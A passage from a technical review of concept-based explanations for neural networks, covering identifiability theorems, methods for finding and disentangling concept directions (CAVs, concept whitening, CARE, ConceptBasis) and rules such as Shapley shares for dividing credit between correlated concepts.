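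This weaker condition admits more images but is not enough by itself. The effects (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also at right angles, so "left edge" and "right edge" would explain the bar just as well as "width" and "position". Similarly, if a sky is divided into "left sky" and "right sky", then "whole sky" and "left minus right" are mixtures of the two halves that satisfy the condition just as well. Leemann and colleagues, who give this example, say the components could equally be "lower sky" and "upper sky", but no mixture of a left and a right half gives an upper half.

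The theorem therefore also requires non-equal magnitude ratios, meaning that between some two images, the strength of every component's effect must change by a different factor. Suppose the left half of the sky responds twice as strongly in a second image, while the right half responds the same. The effects of "whole sky" and "left minus right" are now (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 3, so the false pair is not orthogonal, while the true halves still are. The proof has the same structure as the one for PCA. After rescaling, the first image leaves only a rotation undetermined, and the second image determines that rotation because the magnitude ratios are all different.

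The jack-o'-lantern example fits neither condition well. Darkness dims the whole picture, including the pixels of a flame, so the two components share pixels. If fire mainly makes those pixels brighter, their effects are not at right angles either. Laziness is also doubtful for real networks. Raman and colleagues could often change a concept's score by altering pixels outside the region the concept describes, and some of those alterations were probably unlike any change in the components. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy their conditions strictly and that the results get worse the more an image departs from them, though how much worse has to be measured in experiments.

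### How well the methods recover known components

To score the methods, Leemann and colleagues use the DCI metric (for "disentanglement, completeness, informativeness"). Predictors learn to recover each true component from the discovered concepts, and $P_{ik}$ is the share of concept $i$'s importance that goes to predicting component $k$. With $K$ components, the score of concept $i$ is

$$1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik} .$$

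A concept's score is 1 if the concept helps to predict only one component and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is the average over the concepts. A concept's score also depends on the number of components, so it is not a percentage of purity. A concept whose importance is 80% darkness and 20% fire scores 0.28 if those are the only two components, but 0.72 if there are four more that it doesn't help to predict. The researchers trained on images with correlated components but computed the scores on images without the correlation, so that a concept could not score well by predicting one component from another.

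Leemann and colleagues first built two sets of artificial images, with encoders that met the faithful-encoder assumption exactly. FourBars has three bars that change between black and white and a fourth that moves up and down. Each component affects separate pixels, but all effects are equally strong, so the magnitude ratios are equal. ColorBar has a single bar that changes in colour, width and position, so the effects share pixels but are at right angles and vary in strength. As the theory predicts, the disjointness criterion scored 1.00 on FourBars but 0.26 on ColorBar, while independent mechanisms scored 0.24 on FourBars and 1.00 on ColorBar. A method can therefore fail badly when just one of its conditions is false.

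The next test used trained networks. Shapes3D is a set of computer-generated scenes with six components, including floor colour, background colour, and the size and orientation of an object. The researchers introduced a correlation between two components at a time and trained four kinds of variational autoencoder, each designed to give every component its own axis. They then applied the four discovery methods to the embeddings. The table shows the DCI scores, averaged over five training runs.

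| Autoencoder | Correlated pair | Embedding axes | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Floor, background | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | Floor, background | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| BetaTCVAE | Floor, background | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DipVAE | Floor, background | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |
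| FactorVAE | Orientation, size | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.340 | 0.595 | 0.556 |

The largest gain over the original axes is 29%, in the first row. Disjoint mechanisms had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair. The exception is the last row, where FactorVAE's own axes were better than any the discovery methods found, and disjoint mechanisms lowered the score by 22%. Some of its wins were smaller than the variation between runs.

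No score in the table is close to 1, partly because the networks encode some components nonlinearly, which no choice of directions can undo. Averaging over six components also hides part of the improvement. When Leemann and colleagues scored only the floor and background colours, the best method raised BetaVAE from 0.58 to 0.87.

In further experiments, the components followed a Gaussian distribution and the researchers gradually strengthened the correlation between the two colours. BetaVAE's axes got worse once the correlation exceeded about 0.5. The two new methods stayed ahead by an average of 0.145 up to a correlation of 0.85, but lost their advantage beyond that. Leemann and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the two colours, in which case $D$ no longer has full rank and the colours can't be separated.

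### Classifiers and photographs

Autoencoders have to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, but classifiers, which people more often want explained, may discard whatever doesn't help predict the label. Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier with a six-number embedding on Shapes3D, with eight classes defined by four yes-or-no components. Below, $s$ is the spread of the difference between two correlated components, so a smaller $s$ means a stronger correlation.

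| Method | No correlation | $s=0.2$ | $s=0.15$ | $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

Without correlation, ICA scores by far the highest. Its assumptions hold well because a classifier's embeddings form clusters, so their distribution is very unlike a bell curve. With correlation, ICA's score drops by half and disjoint mechanisms scores highest, though at $s=0.2$ its lead over PCA is within measurement error. ICA partly recovers at the strongest correlation, because the two correlated components then behave almost like a single component that is independent of the rest. The low scores matter more to an analyst than the ranking, because no method exceeded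 0.435 with correlated components, and even the best directions were still substantially mixed.

Results were also weaker on MPI3D, a set of real photographs of a robot arm. One of the two new methods had the best score in 7 of 12 combinations, and for BetaTCVAE the network's own axes scored best every time. No score exceeded 0.383. The autoencoders reconstructed the background well but blurred the arm and the object it held, so Leemann and colleagues think the embeddings may not have contained the details the methods were supposed to separate.

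For a realistic case, the researchers looked for 30 directions in the 512-number embedding of a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species in the CUB photographs with 77% accuracy. Nobody knows the components that generated these photographs, so they could not compute a DCI score. Instead, for each end of each direction, they averaged the readings by species and found which of CUB's 312 annotated attributes gave the most similar ranking of species. One direction, for example, runs from black birds to white birds. The average rank correlation of the 30 best matches was 0.559 for disjoint mechanisms, 0.545 for ConceptSHAP (an earlier discovery method), 0.440 for PCA and 0.390 for ICA.

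That is weak evidence that the method found the true components. With 312 attributes to choose from, almost any direction will resemble one of them, and the researchers report that PCA and ICA did little better than random directions. Bird attributes are also strongly correlated across species, so a direction that ranks species by white plumage may instead reflect another trait that white birds share. The theorems also don't strictly apply here, since they assume as many components as the embedding has dimensions.

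Based on these assumptions, Leemann and colleagues recommend ICA if there is evidence that the components are independent, and disjoint mechanisms for images with dependent components. Independent mechanisms may also suit data other than images, but its loss proved harder to minimise. Both new methods took about three times as long as PCA or ICA. When the number of steps was reduced to make the times equal, disjoint mechanisms still scored best in 10 of the 12 Shapes3D combinations.

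### Later results

The 2023 versions of all four theorems require each component to add a fixed vector to the embedding, and the number of components to equal the number of dimensions. Researchers have since relaxed these and other conditions, but each time replaced them with different ones.

Squires and Ravikumar explain why a replacement is needed. They treat concept discovery as the search for a model of how the embeddings arose, with a distribution of concepts and a rule that turns concepts into embeddings. Two such models may produce exactly the same embeddings. Assumptions about the rule and assumptions about the distribution each limit how the concepts of one model can relate to those of the other. The concepts are identifiable if the only relations that satisfy both sets of limits are harmless, such as a change of order. In ICA, a linear rule allows every invertible mixture, and assuming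 independent, non-Gaussian concepts excludes all of them except reordering and rescaling. An analyst who weakens one set of assumptions has to strengthen the other to keep the concepts identifiable.

Their framework also allows the link between concepts and embeddings to be random, which the earlier theorems did not, and this adds a new ambiguity. In one of their examples, a feature takes two values, A and B, equally often. One model that fits has two equally common concepts, one that always produces A and one that always produces B. Another has a concept in three quarters of the inputs that produces A two thirds of the time and B otherwise, and a concept in the remaining quarter that always produces B. When B appears, only one concept is possible under the first model, but both are equally likely under the second. The main theorem rules out such cases by requiring the randomness to work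 the same way in every model under consideration, as it does when the same kind of noise is added at the end.

#### Class labels in place of linearity

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) relies on differences between classes instead of linearity. The concepts may be of any kind and may combine into an image in almost any smooth and reversible way. The method needs each image's class but no concept labels. It also needs **structural diversity**, which means that for each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class involves that concept and the others together involve all the remaining concepts.

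For darkness and fire, three classes would be enough: jack-o'-lanterns, which involve both, night streets, which involve only darkness, and bonfires in daylight, which involve only fire. Comparing jack-o'-lanterns with night streets isolates fire, and comparing them with daylight bonfires isolates darkness. If every class involved both or neither, the condition would fail. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that are all furry and all bark, so they differ in none of the listed concepts. Even when the condition fails, their theory guarantees that, for any two classes, the concepts that only one of them involves can be separated from all the concepts of the other, even if the rest stay mixed.

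The hardest new condition to defend is that concepts must be independent within each class. People light the candle in a pumpkin when it gets dark, so darkness and fire would remain correlated among photographs of jack-o'-lanterns. The guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because it recovers each concept only up to an arbitrary invertible function. The order of the readings is therefore meaningful, but the distances between them may not be, and order alone is not enough to compute a contribution as a weight times an amount.

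Leemann and colleagues analyse the embedding of an existing network, whereas Zheng and colleagues fit a new generative model to the images. Their theorem is therefore about the components of the data, and an auditor would still have to check whether the audited network uses them. On synthetic data, the recovered concepts matched the true ones better when the data met the theorem's conditions than when it lacked the required structure. In pictures of clothing, the researchers recognised concepts such as sleeve length and heel height, but some of the concepts they found in pictures of faces remained entangled.

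#### Pairs of directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues keep the linear encoding but drop their earlier method's requirement that decoding directions be perpendicular. They also allow the embedding to contain "distractors", directions that carry noise or unrelated information. Their method finds decoding directions by clustering small patches of many images, assuming that each patch contains only a few concepts. It then finds each concept's encoding direction by measuring how the embedding varies with the concept's reading, using the covariance formula from Haufe and colleagues.

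That formula gives the wrong direction when concepts exclude each other. Suppose every patch shows either fire or sky, never both, so the amount of sky is 1 minus the amount of fire. The formula then returns the fire direction minus the sky direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only patches that contain the concept, and assume that the amounts of different concepts vary independently among those patches. This removes the effect of exclusion, but other correlations can remain. If flames look stronger in darker pictures, for example, the fire direction will still include some of the direction for darkness.

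They also use information from the network's later layers, which the other methods do not use. Their training objective favours directions for which the network's prediction becomes uncertain when every concept is at the threshold between present and absent. This assumption about how networks use concepts is plausible but unproven, and the paper contains no identifiability theorem.

Its main evidence of recovery is an experiment with three concepts and two distractors in an eight-dimensional space. The method found all three concepts without error, and its encoding directions lined up with the true ones. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that keeps each decoding direction perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts, the error in the recovered amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31. However, they generated the data to fit their own model, with a clear gap between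 the amounts for present and absent concepts.

The method was also tested on five trained image classifiers, where the true directions are unknown. In a ResNet-18 with 512 directions, the concept detectors had an average precision of 0.82 for the concepts they were named after, compared with 0.69 for individual neurons. But moving along the new directions affected the network's predictions less than moving along single neurons did (0.61 versus 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1). PCA directions had the largest effect (0.74) and the lowest precision (0.25). The directions that are easiest to name are therefore not necessarily the ones that affect the output most.

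#### Dependent concepts in language models

Concepts in text are rarely independent, and a language model may represent more of them than its embedding has dimensions. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows any dependence between concepts and proves that a language model's embedding is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept's possible values, given the text so far. The theorem requires that the model's output vectors span the embedding space, that changing the next word shifts the concepts' probabilities only slightly, and that the text almost completely determines which concepts are present.

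The last condition matters for entanglement. If a story mentions a dark night but leaves open whether there is a campfire, a good estimate of the probability of fire depends on the darkness. Even a method that recovered this probability perfectly would return a "fire" reading that carries information about darkness. The effect disappears only when the text makes clear whether there is a campfire.

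The theorem describes what the mixture contains but does not guarantee that a method can undo it. Liu and colleagues say that many sets of concepts fit the same embeddings, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. They therefore assume that only a few concepts are present in any text. Theorems about sparse data can then guarantee a unique answer under ideal conditions, but the researchers warn that limited data and imperfect optimisation often violate those conditions. They tested 12 versions on several families of language models and report better results than with sparse autoencoders. They judged the results against linear probes trained on pairs of texts, so any mixing in the probes also affects these tests.

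Sometimes the data determine the space spanned by a group of concept directions but not the individual directions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies a model of related prediction tasks whose answers depend on the input only through a few shared directions. The tasks determine the space these directions span, but rotating the directions within that space fits equally well. The paper concludes that the meaningful target is "the subspace, not a particular basis for its coordinates".

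Such a result lets a concept explanation credit a group of concepts, but not divide the credit among them. If darkness and fire span a known plane, an analyst could correctly report that together they added 2 points to the jack-o'-lantern score, but would need further information, such as labelled examples, to say how many of those points came from darkness.

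## Do labelled examples and perpendicular directions solve the problem?

Labelled examples can identify a concept's direction, which the embeddings alone leave open. If an analyst knows which pictures contain fire, the fire direction is the one in which those pictures differ from the rest. But pictures of fire also tend to be dark, so the problem of concepts that occur together returns. Several methods try to address this by training all the concept directions jointly and pushing them towards right angles, on the assumption that a network encodes distinct concepts in perpendicular directions.

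### Uncorrelated axes inside the network

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, built this idea into the network itself. Their module replaces one normalisation layer of an image classifier and works in two steps. First it "whitens" the embeddings, which means that it centres and rescales them until every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. Rotating whitened data leaves it white, so the module can then choose the rotation that puts named concepts on the axes. Let $\bar\psi_j$ be the average whitened embedding of the example pictures for concept $j$. The module looks for perpendicular axes $q_1,\dots,q_k$ of length one that maximise

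$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j^\top \bar\psi_j .$$

Training consists of ordinary classification, interrupted every 20 batches by a small update of the rotation. One pass over the training data is enough to convert a pretrained network.

On a large set of scene photographs, the conversion changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a ResNet-18, the average cosine similarity between embeddings of pictures showing different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues also trained a network to classify the same concepts without whitening, but this did not separate the concepts, and the average stayed at about 0.74.

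However, uncorrelated axes represent correlated concepts poorly. Suppose that the amounts of airplane and sky each have variance 1, have a correlation of 0.5 and otherwise play symmetrical roles. The closest uncorrelated axes are 1.12 × airplane − 0.30 × sky and 1.12 × sky − 0.30 × airplane, so adding sky to a picture lowers its score on the airplane axis. Chen and colleagues concede that complete decorrelation may be too strong for airplane and sky, and suggest grouping related concepts and decorrelating only the groups from one another.

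Whitening also changes the network, so the explanation describes the converted classifier, not the original. An auditor who has to explain a model already in use needs a method that doesn't change it.

### Estimating the encoding direction

An ordinary CAV comes from a classifier that predicts the concept label from the embedding. Pahde and colleagues reverse the regression and predict each number in the embedding from the label. For an embedding $e$ and a label $t$, the result is

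$$h=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(e,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)},$$

which they call a pattern-based CAV. With yes-or-no labels, it equals the difference between the average embeddings of pictures with and without the concept. It estimates an encoding direction, and noise unrelated to the label does not tilt it on average.

Pahde and colleagues tested pattern-based CAVs on pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. They added timestamps to skin images, brightened hand X-rays and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable body parts. The difference between the two embeddings in a pair gives the concept's true direction for that picture. At all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, pattern-based CAVs were significantly closer to the true direction than CAVs from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. However, the SVM's CAVs were better at separating pictures with the concept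 from those without it.

The difference also affected TCAV scores. Each bird class had one defining body part, so the network had to use that part, and the part's score should have been far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, but classifier-based CAVs did so in only one.

Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore the timestamp by penalizing sensitivity along a CAV. In a ResNet-18, accuracy on skin images that all carried a timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based CAV, and to 60% with the best of the others. But the pattern-based CAV also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, while the other CAVs kept it at 82% or more. The pattern-based CAV may have contained something else needed for diagnosis.

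Rane and colleagues point out that a score computed for one concept at a time credits whatever two concepts share to both of them. A difference of averages has this weakness. For example, when most fires in a probe dataset were dark, the fire direction included half the darkness direction.

### Training many CAVs together

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, address this by making the CAVs depend on one another. Their main example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions. When the researchers moved a face's embedding in an image generator along the "necktie" CAV and decoded the result, the face gained a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses.

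Their method starts from pattern-based CAVs and adjusts them all at once. If the rows of $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length one, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the error of the pattern regression, which keeps each CAV close to the direction its labels support. The matrix $CC^\top$ holds the cosine between every pair of CAVs, and the second term adds up the squares of all cosines between different concepts. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 appears twice in the matrix, so it adds $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty, and a second weight, $\beta$, can raise or lower it for chosen pairs. During training, the researchers track how well each CAV still detects its concept, measured by AUC, so they can stop before detection gets too much worse.

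Separation is 1 minus the average absolute cosine with the other CAVs. After 300 passes, it was at or near its maximum of 1 for both datasets and both networks. In most cases, average AUC rose slightly at first and then settled a little below its starting value. On CelebA, detection improved most for "pale skin", got worse most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair". With $\alpha$ between $10^{-4}$ and 1, training from random starting vectors gave perfectly perpendicular CAVs and a slightly higher AUC than no penalty. With much larger values of $\alpha$, detection collapsed, because any perpendicular vectors satisfy the penalty, including meaningless ones.

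Neither perpendicular directions nor a high AUC shows that the concepts are now separate. The loss directly rewards perpendicular directions, so achieving them shows only that the optimiser worked. A high AUC is weak evidence because a "necktie" CAV that partly detects moustaches will still score well on photographs in which neckties and moustaches tend to appear together.

The interventions are more informative. In the examples shown, the generator added neckties without moustaches when it used the adjusted CAV. Erogullari and colleagues also added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the rest, so that a hair-colour classifier would learn it as a shortcut. They then placed a white box in half the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp CAV from the embeddings made the classifier only slightly more robust to timestamps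 and clearly less accurate on clean pictures. Subtracting the adjusted CAV gave good accuracy both on pictures with timestamps and on clean ones. This is a favourable case for making the directions perpendicular, because the researchers created the correlation themselves and the box and the timestamp are unrelated objects.

### Does a right angle prevent collateral damage?

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compared 16 ways of computing CAVs, though not the penalty from Erogullari and colleagues. To remove a concept, they subtract the part of the embedding that lies along its CAV:

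$$\bar h=h-(v^\top h)\,v .$$

Collateral damage is the accuracy a classifier then loses on pictures that never contained the concept. On CelebA, the classifier had to tell men from women, and the other 39 attributes served as concepts. The similarity column below gives each CAV's highest cosine similarity with any other CAV, averaged over the concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Highest similarity | Collateral damage (points) |
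|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| AurA on SAE features | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Pattern-based CAV | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 |

The pattern-based CAV, which came closest to the truth in the tests by Pahde and colleagues, did badly here, probably because concepts co-occur. In CelebA, the average difference between people with and without a necktie is largely the difference between men and women, so removing it also removes information the classifier needs. An SVM can ignore most of that difference if other evidence shows the necktie more directly.

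Nearly parallel CAVs don't always lead to more damage, as the third row shows. AurA weights each number in the representation by how well it detects the concept on its own. When applied to sparse-autoencoder features, it produced CAVs that were each almost parallel to at least one other, yet it did the least damage of all. Low damage can also mean that the method removed very little. Zaigrajew and colleagues could not check whether the concept was gone on CelebA, because the dataset has no pairs of pictures with and without an attribute.

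They could check it on pictures they had watermarked. The score below is the share of the lost accuracy that removal did not restore, so 0 means that all of it was restored.

| Method | Watermark "husky" on cats | Watermark "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Pattern-based CAV | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| LAT | 0.04 | 0.15 |

LAT, which finds the main direction of the differences between paired pictures, gave the best repair in both columns although it was poor at detecting the watermark. The ranking from CelebA reverses because the paired pictures differ only in the watermark, so a difference of averages picks up no other concept. For blurred and noisy pictures, no method in the main comparison restored more than a fifth of the lost accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that detection scores are not enough to judge entanglement or damage, and that similarity between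 CAVs does not predict the outcome of removal.

### One concept in several settings

A network may also encode the same concept differently in different settings. Fire at night and fire in daylight might have partly different directions, and a CAV trained on both could mix fire with the difference between day and night. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, propose a method for language models, CARE, that separates these parts. The analyst labels each example with its setting, or "environment", as well as with the concept. CARE then learns one shared direction $\hat w_0$ and, for each environment $z$, a perpendicular remainder $\hat w_z^{\perp}$, both of length one. It predicts the concept from

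$$\hat w_0^\top h+\hat w_z^{\perp\top}h+b .$$

The shared direction can also be used alone when the environment is unknown.

One of the tests was whether a sentence's subject is plural. In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects stood in simple sentences and 95% of the plural ones in sentences with a relative clause. Karlekar and colleagues then tested the directions on data with the same link, no link and the reverse link. For one layer of GPT-2, a small older language model, the accuracies were:

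| Method | Same link | No link | Reverse link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |

A probe that used only the sentence type would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference of means gets almost exactly these scores, so the direction labelled "plural" was a direction for relative clauses, and an ordinary test set would not have shown this.

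One of CARE's two versions was significantly the most accurate method in 28 of 30 comparisons across three tasks and several models, but it was not always accurate enough to use. For example, for harmful requests in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction scored 44.5% under the reverse link, better than logistic regression (33.6%) but worse than guessing. CARE also had the strongest effect on the model's behaviour in 19 of the 30 comparisons, often with the remainder included.

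CARE's use of perpendicular directions assumes little about the network, since any vector can be split into a part along the shared direction and a part perpendicular to it. Giving both parts length one is more restrictive, because it fixes the angle between the shared direction and each environment's full direction at 45°, however much the environments differ.

### When the true angle is acute

Treating the directions of two different concepts as perpendicular is an assumption about the network, and it can be false. Suppose a network encodes darkness along (1, 0) and fire along (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. Rotating each direction outwards by 15° gives the closest perpendicular pair. An explanation based on the new pair calculates each concept's contribution by multiplying the embedding's projection onto the concept's new direction by the effect of a step along that direction.

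| Network's score | Picture | True contributions (darkness, fire) | With forced right angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × darkness | Dark, no fire | 2, 0 | 2.15, −0.15 |
| 2 × darkness | Bright, with fire | 0, 0 | 0.58, −0.58 |
| 2 × darkness + 2 × fire | Dark, no fire | 2, 0 | 1.58, 0.42 |

In the last row, fire gets 0.42 points of credit for a picture without a flame, and darkness loses the same amount. The usual checks would not reveal this, because the directions are perpendicular, the totals are correct, and each direction still ranks every picture with its concept above every picture without it, so the AUC is 1 for both.

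The same correction can be exactly right in another network. Suppose that the true directions are perpendicular and of equal length, that half the labelled pictures are dark and half contain fire, and that the two labels have a correlation of 0.5. The pattern-based CAVs are then

$$d_{\text{fire}}+0.5\,d_{\text{dark}}\quad\text{and}\quad d_{\text{dark}}+0.5\,d_{\text{fire}},$$

with a cosine of 0.8. The closest perpendicular pair is the true pair. The angle between two CAVs does not show whether the labelled examples or the network caused it, so an analyst can't tell from the angle alone whether forcing a right angle will help.

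Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, separate the two causes by regressing the embeddings on all the concept labels at once. With $Y$ for the centred labels, $Z$ for the centred embeddings and $n$ for the number of pictures, the directions are the rows of

$$B=\left(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n}+\alpha I\right)^{-1}\frac{Y^\top Z}{n},$$

where a small $\alpha$ keeps the estimate stable. In effect, the regression compares pictures with and without fire that are equally dark. If the concepts add up linearly and $\alpha$ is negligible, it recovers the true encoding directions at any angle.

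They tried this with 256 concepts on photographs of everyday objects, using embeddings of 256 numbers each. The typical overlap between directions (the root mean square of the cosines) was 0.171 for differences of means and 0.111 for the joint regression, compared with about 0.06 for random directions in a space of this size. So co-occurrence in the labels explains only part of the overlap. The rest may come from the way the embeddings encode the concepts, or from concepts missing from the list, which the regression cannot control for.

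Joint regression also needs pictures that break the correlation, such as fires in daylight. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that ordinary labelled probes recovered known concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.5, and did worse beyond that.

Once the encoding directions are known, the decoding direction of fire only needs to be perpendicular to the encoding direction of darkness, as in the loss from Doumanoglou and colleagues. The encoding directions don't need to be perpendicular to each other. In the 60° example, the decoding direction of fire is (0, 1.15), and using it with its counterpart for darkness gives the correct contributions in every row of the table.

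### Right angles as an approximation

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect angles close to 90° between some concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they consider linear classifiers that are trained on some combinations of concepts but must work on all of them, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For yes-or-no concepts and standard training, they prove that this requires each embedding to be a sum of one part per concept, and the directions from "absent" to "present" to be perpendicular for different concepts.

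Real models satisfy these conditions only partly. Uselis and colleagues found that representations in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO can be partly described as sums of nearly perpendicular parts, one for each concept. Models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations of concepts. The argument is most convincing for concepts that combine freely, such as an object and its colour.

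Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence that a network has separated two concepts, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, like the one behind the jack-o'-lantern explanation, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also proves that different features can have almost parallel directions and still be readable. Its theory rules this out only if the vectors that encode and read the features all have lengths near 1.

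Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the inner product used to measure the angle between them. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses an inner product adjusted for the covariance of a language model's output vectors, under which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. The same directions may be far from perpendicular under the ordinary inner product that the CAV penalty uses. Stretching the space in a suitable direction can make any two distinct directions perpendicular, so a right angle means little without a reason for choosing the inner product.

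For many purposes, the approximation is still good enough. In a network that uses darkness and fire equally, making directions with a cosine of 0.5 perpendicular gives fire 21% of the credit for a dark picture without fire. With a cosine of 0.1, fire gets 5%. Zhou and Gerych also found that perpendicular directions helped identify images. They added up an image's readings for ten attributes and checked whether this placed the right image among the top five of 278. The success rate rose from 57.5% with the directions from the joint regression to 65.7% with the closest perpendicular set. Retraining the embeddings to separate the concepts raised it to 72.8%, but an explanation then describes the retrained embeddings rather than the original ones.

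The approximation is hardest to defend for concepts that are related by definition. CelebA's attributes include "goatee" and "no beard", which exclude each other, and "moustache" and "5 o'clock shadow", which are both facial hair. A penalty that treats all 40 attributes alike pushes these pairs towards right angles as strongly as it pushes beards and neckties. An analyst can use Erogullari and colleagues' pair weights to relax the penalty for such pairs, but has to decide which overlaps follow from the concepts' definitions and which come from the photographs.

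## How should credit be divided when concepts occur together?

When two concepts such as darkness and fire occur together, part of the variation in a network's score correlates with both, and the correlation alone doesn't show which one to credit. Better directions don't solve this problem, which remains even if an analyst can read both concepts perfectly. An explanation that gives each concept a single number therefore needs a rule for dividing the shared part. Statisticians have compared such rules in regression for decades, and several methods now apply them to concepts.

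### Four rules for one correlation

Suppose a network's jack-o'-lantern score equals the amount of darkness in the picture, and fire plays no part. Across the audit images, darkness and fire each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. $R^2$ is the share of the score's variance that a linear regression can explain from a given set of concepts. It is 1 for darkness alone, $0.6^2=0.36$ for fire alone, and 1 for the two together.

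A concept's marginal share is the $R^2$ it achieves alone. Its unique share, also called conditional, is the drop in $R^2$ when the analyst removes that concept and keeps the others. A sequential rule adds the concepts one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in $R^2$. The Shapley share, which comes from game theory, is the average of a concept's sequential shares over all possible orders. Fire adds 0.36 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley share is 0.18.

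Suppose a second network's score is darkness plus fire. The score's variance is $1+1+2\times0.6=3.2$ and its covariance with either concept is 1.6, so each concept alone explains $1.6^2/3.2=0.8$ of the variance.

| Rule | Score = darkness (darkness, fire) | Score = darkness + fire (darkness, fire) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1, 0.36 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Unique | 0.64, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Shapley | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.5, 0.5 |
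| Sequential, darkness first | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |

These numbers illustrate the rules and don't come from running any published method. The first three rows follow from formulas that Iooss and Prieur (2017) derive for two correlated inputs in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*.

The marginal share measures how well the amount of fire alone predicts the score. The unique share measures how much worse the prediction from all the concepts gets without fire. A sequential share measures how much fire improves the prediction from the concepts ahead of it. The Shapley share matches no single prediction task, but it divides the overlap evenly, which suits cases where there is no reason to put one concept first. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) interprets it as a variable's contribution to the overall $R^2$, because the shares always add up to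 that total. Sequential shares also add up to the total. Marginal shares count the overlap twice, so they add up to 1.36 and 1.6 in the two columns, while unique shares leave it out and add up to 0.64 and 0.4.

The sequential rule describes the first network perfectly, but only because darkness comes first. If fire came first, it would get 0.36. The second network uses both concepts equally, yet the rule gives whichever comes first four times as much credit as the other. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes this dependence on order as the main drawback of a "first come first serve system".

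All the rules also depend on the concept amounts being correct. In the earlier mixture, each reported concept also contains half of the other. Suppose the true amounts are independent, with variance 1, and the score depends on darkness alone. Reported darkness then explains 0.8 of the score's variance, reported fire explains 0.2, and together they explain all of it. Every rule in the table gives fire a share of 0.2, although the score does not depend on fire. An analyst could find this agreement reassuring, but every rule divides the credit between the mixed concepts instead of the true ones.

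### Credit for a concept that does nothing

The Shapley share of 0.18 in the first column is false as a statement about the network. Iooss and Prieur point out that an input the model doesn't contain can get a share if it correlates with one it does contain. For a correlation of $\rho$, that share is $\rho^2/2$, which approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the example of the output $x_1+x_2+0.001x_3$, where $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Although $x_3$ hardly affects the output, its Shapley share is 0.20.

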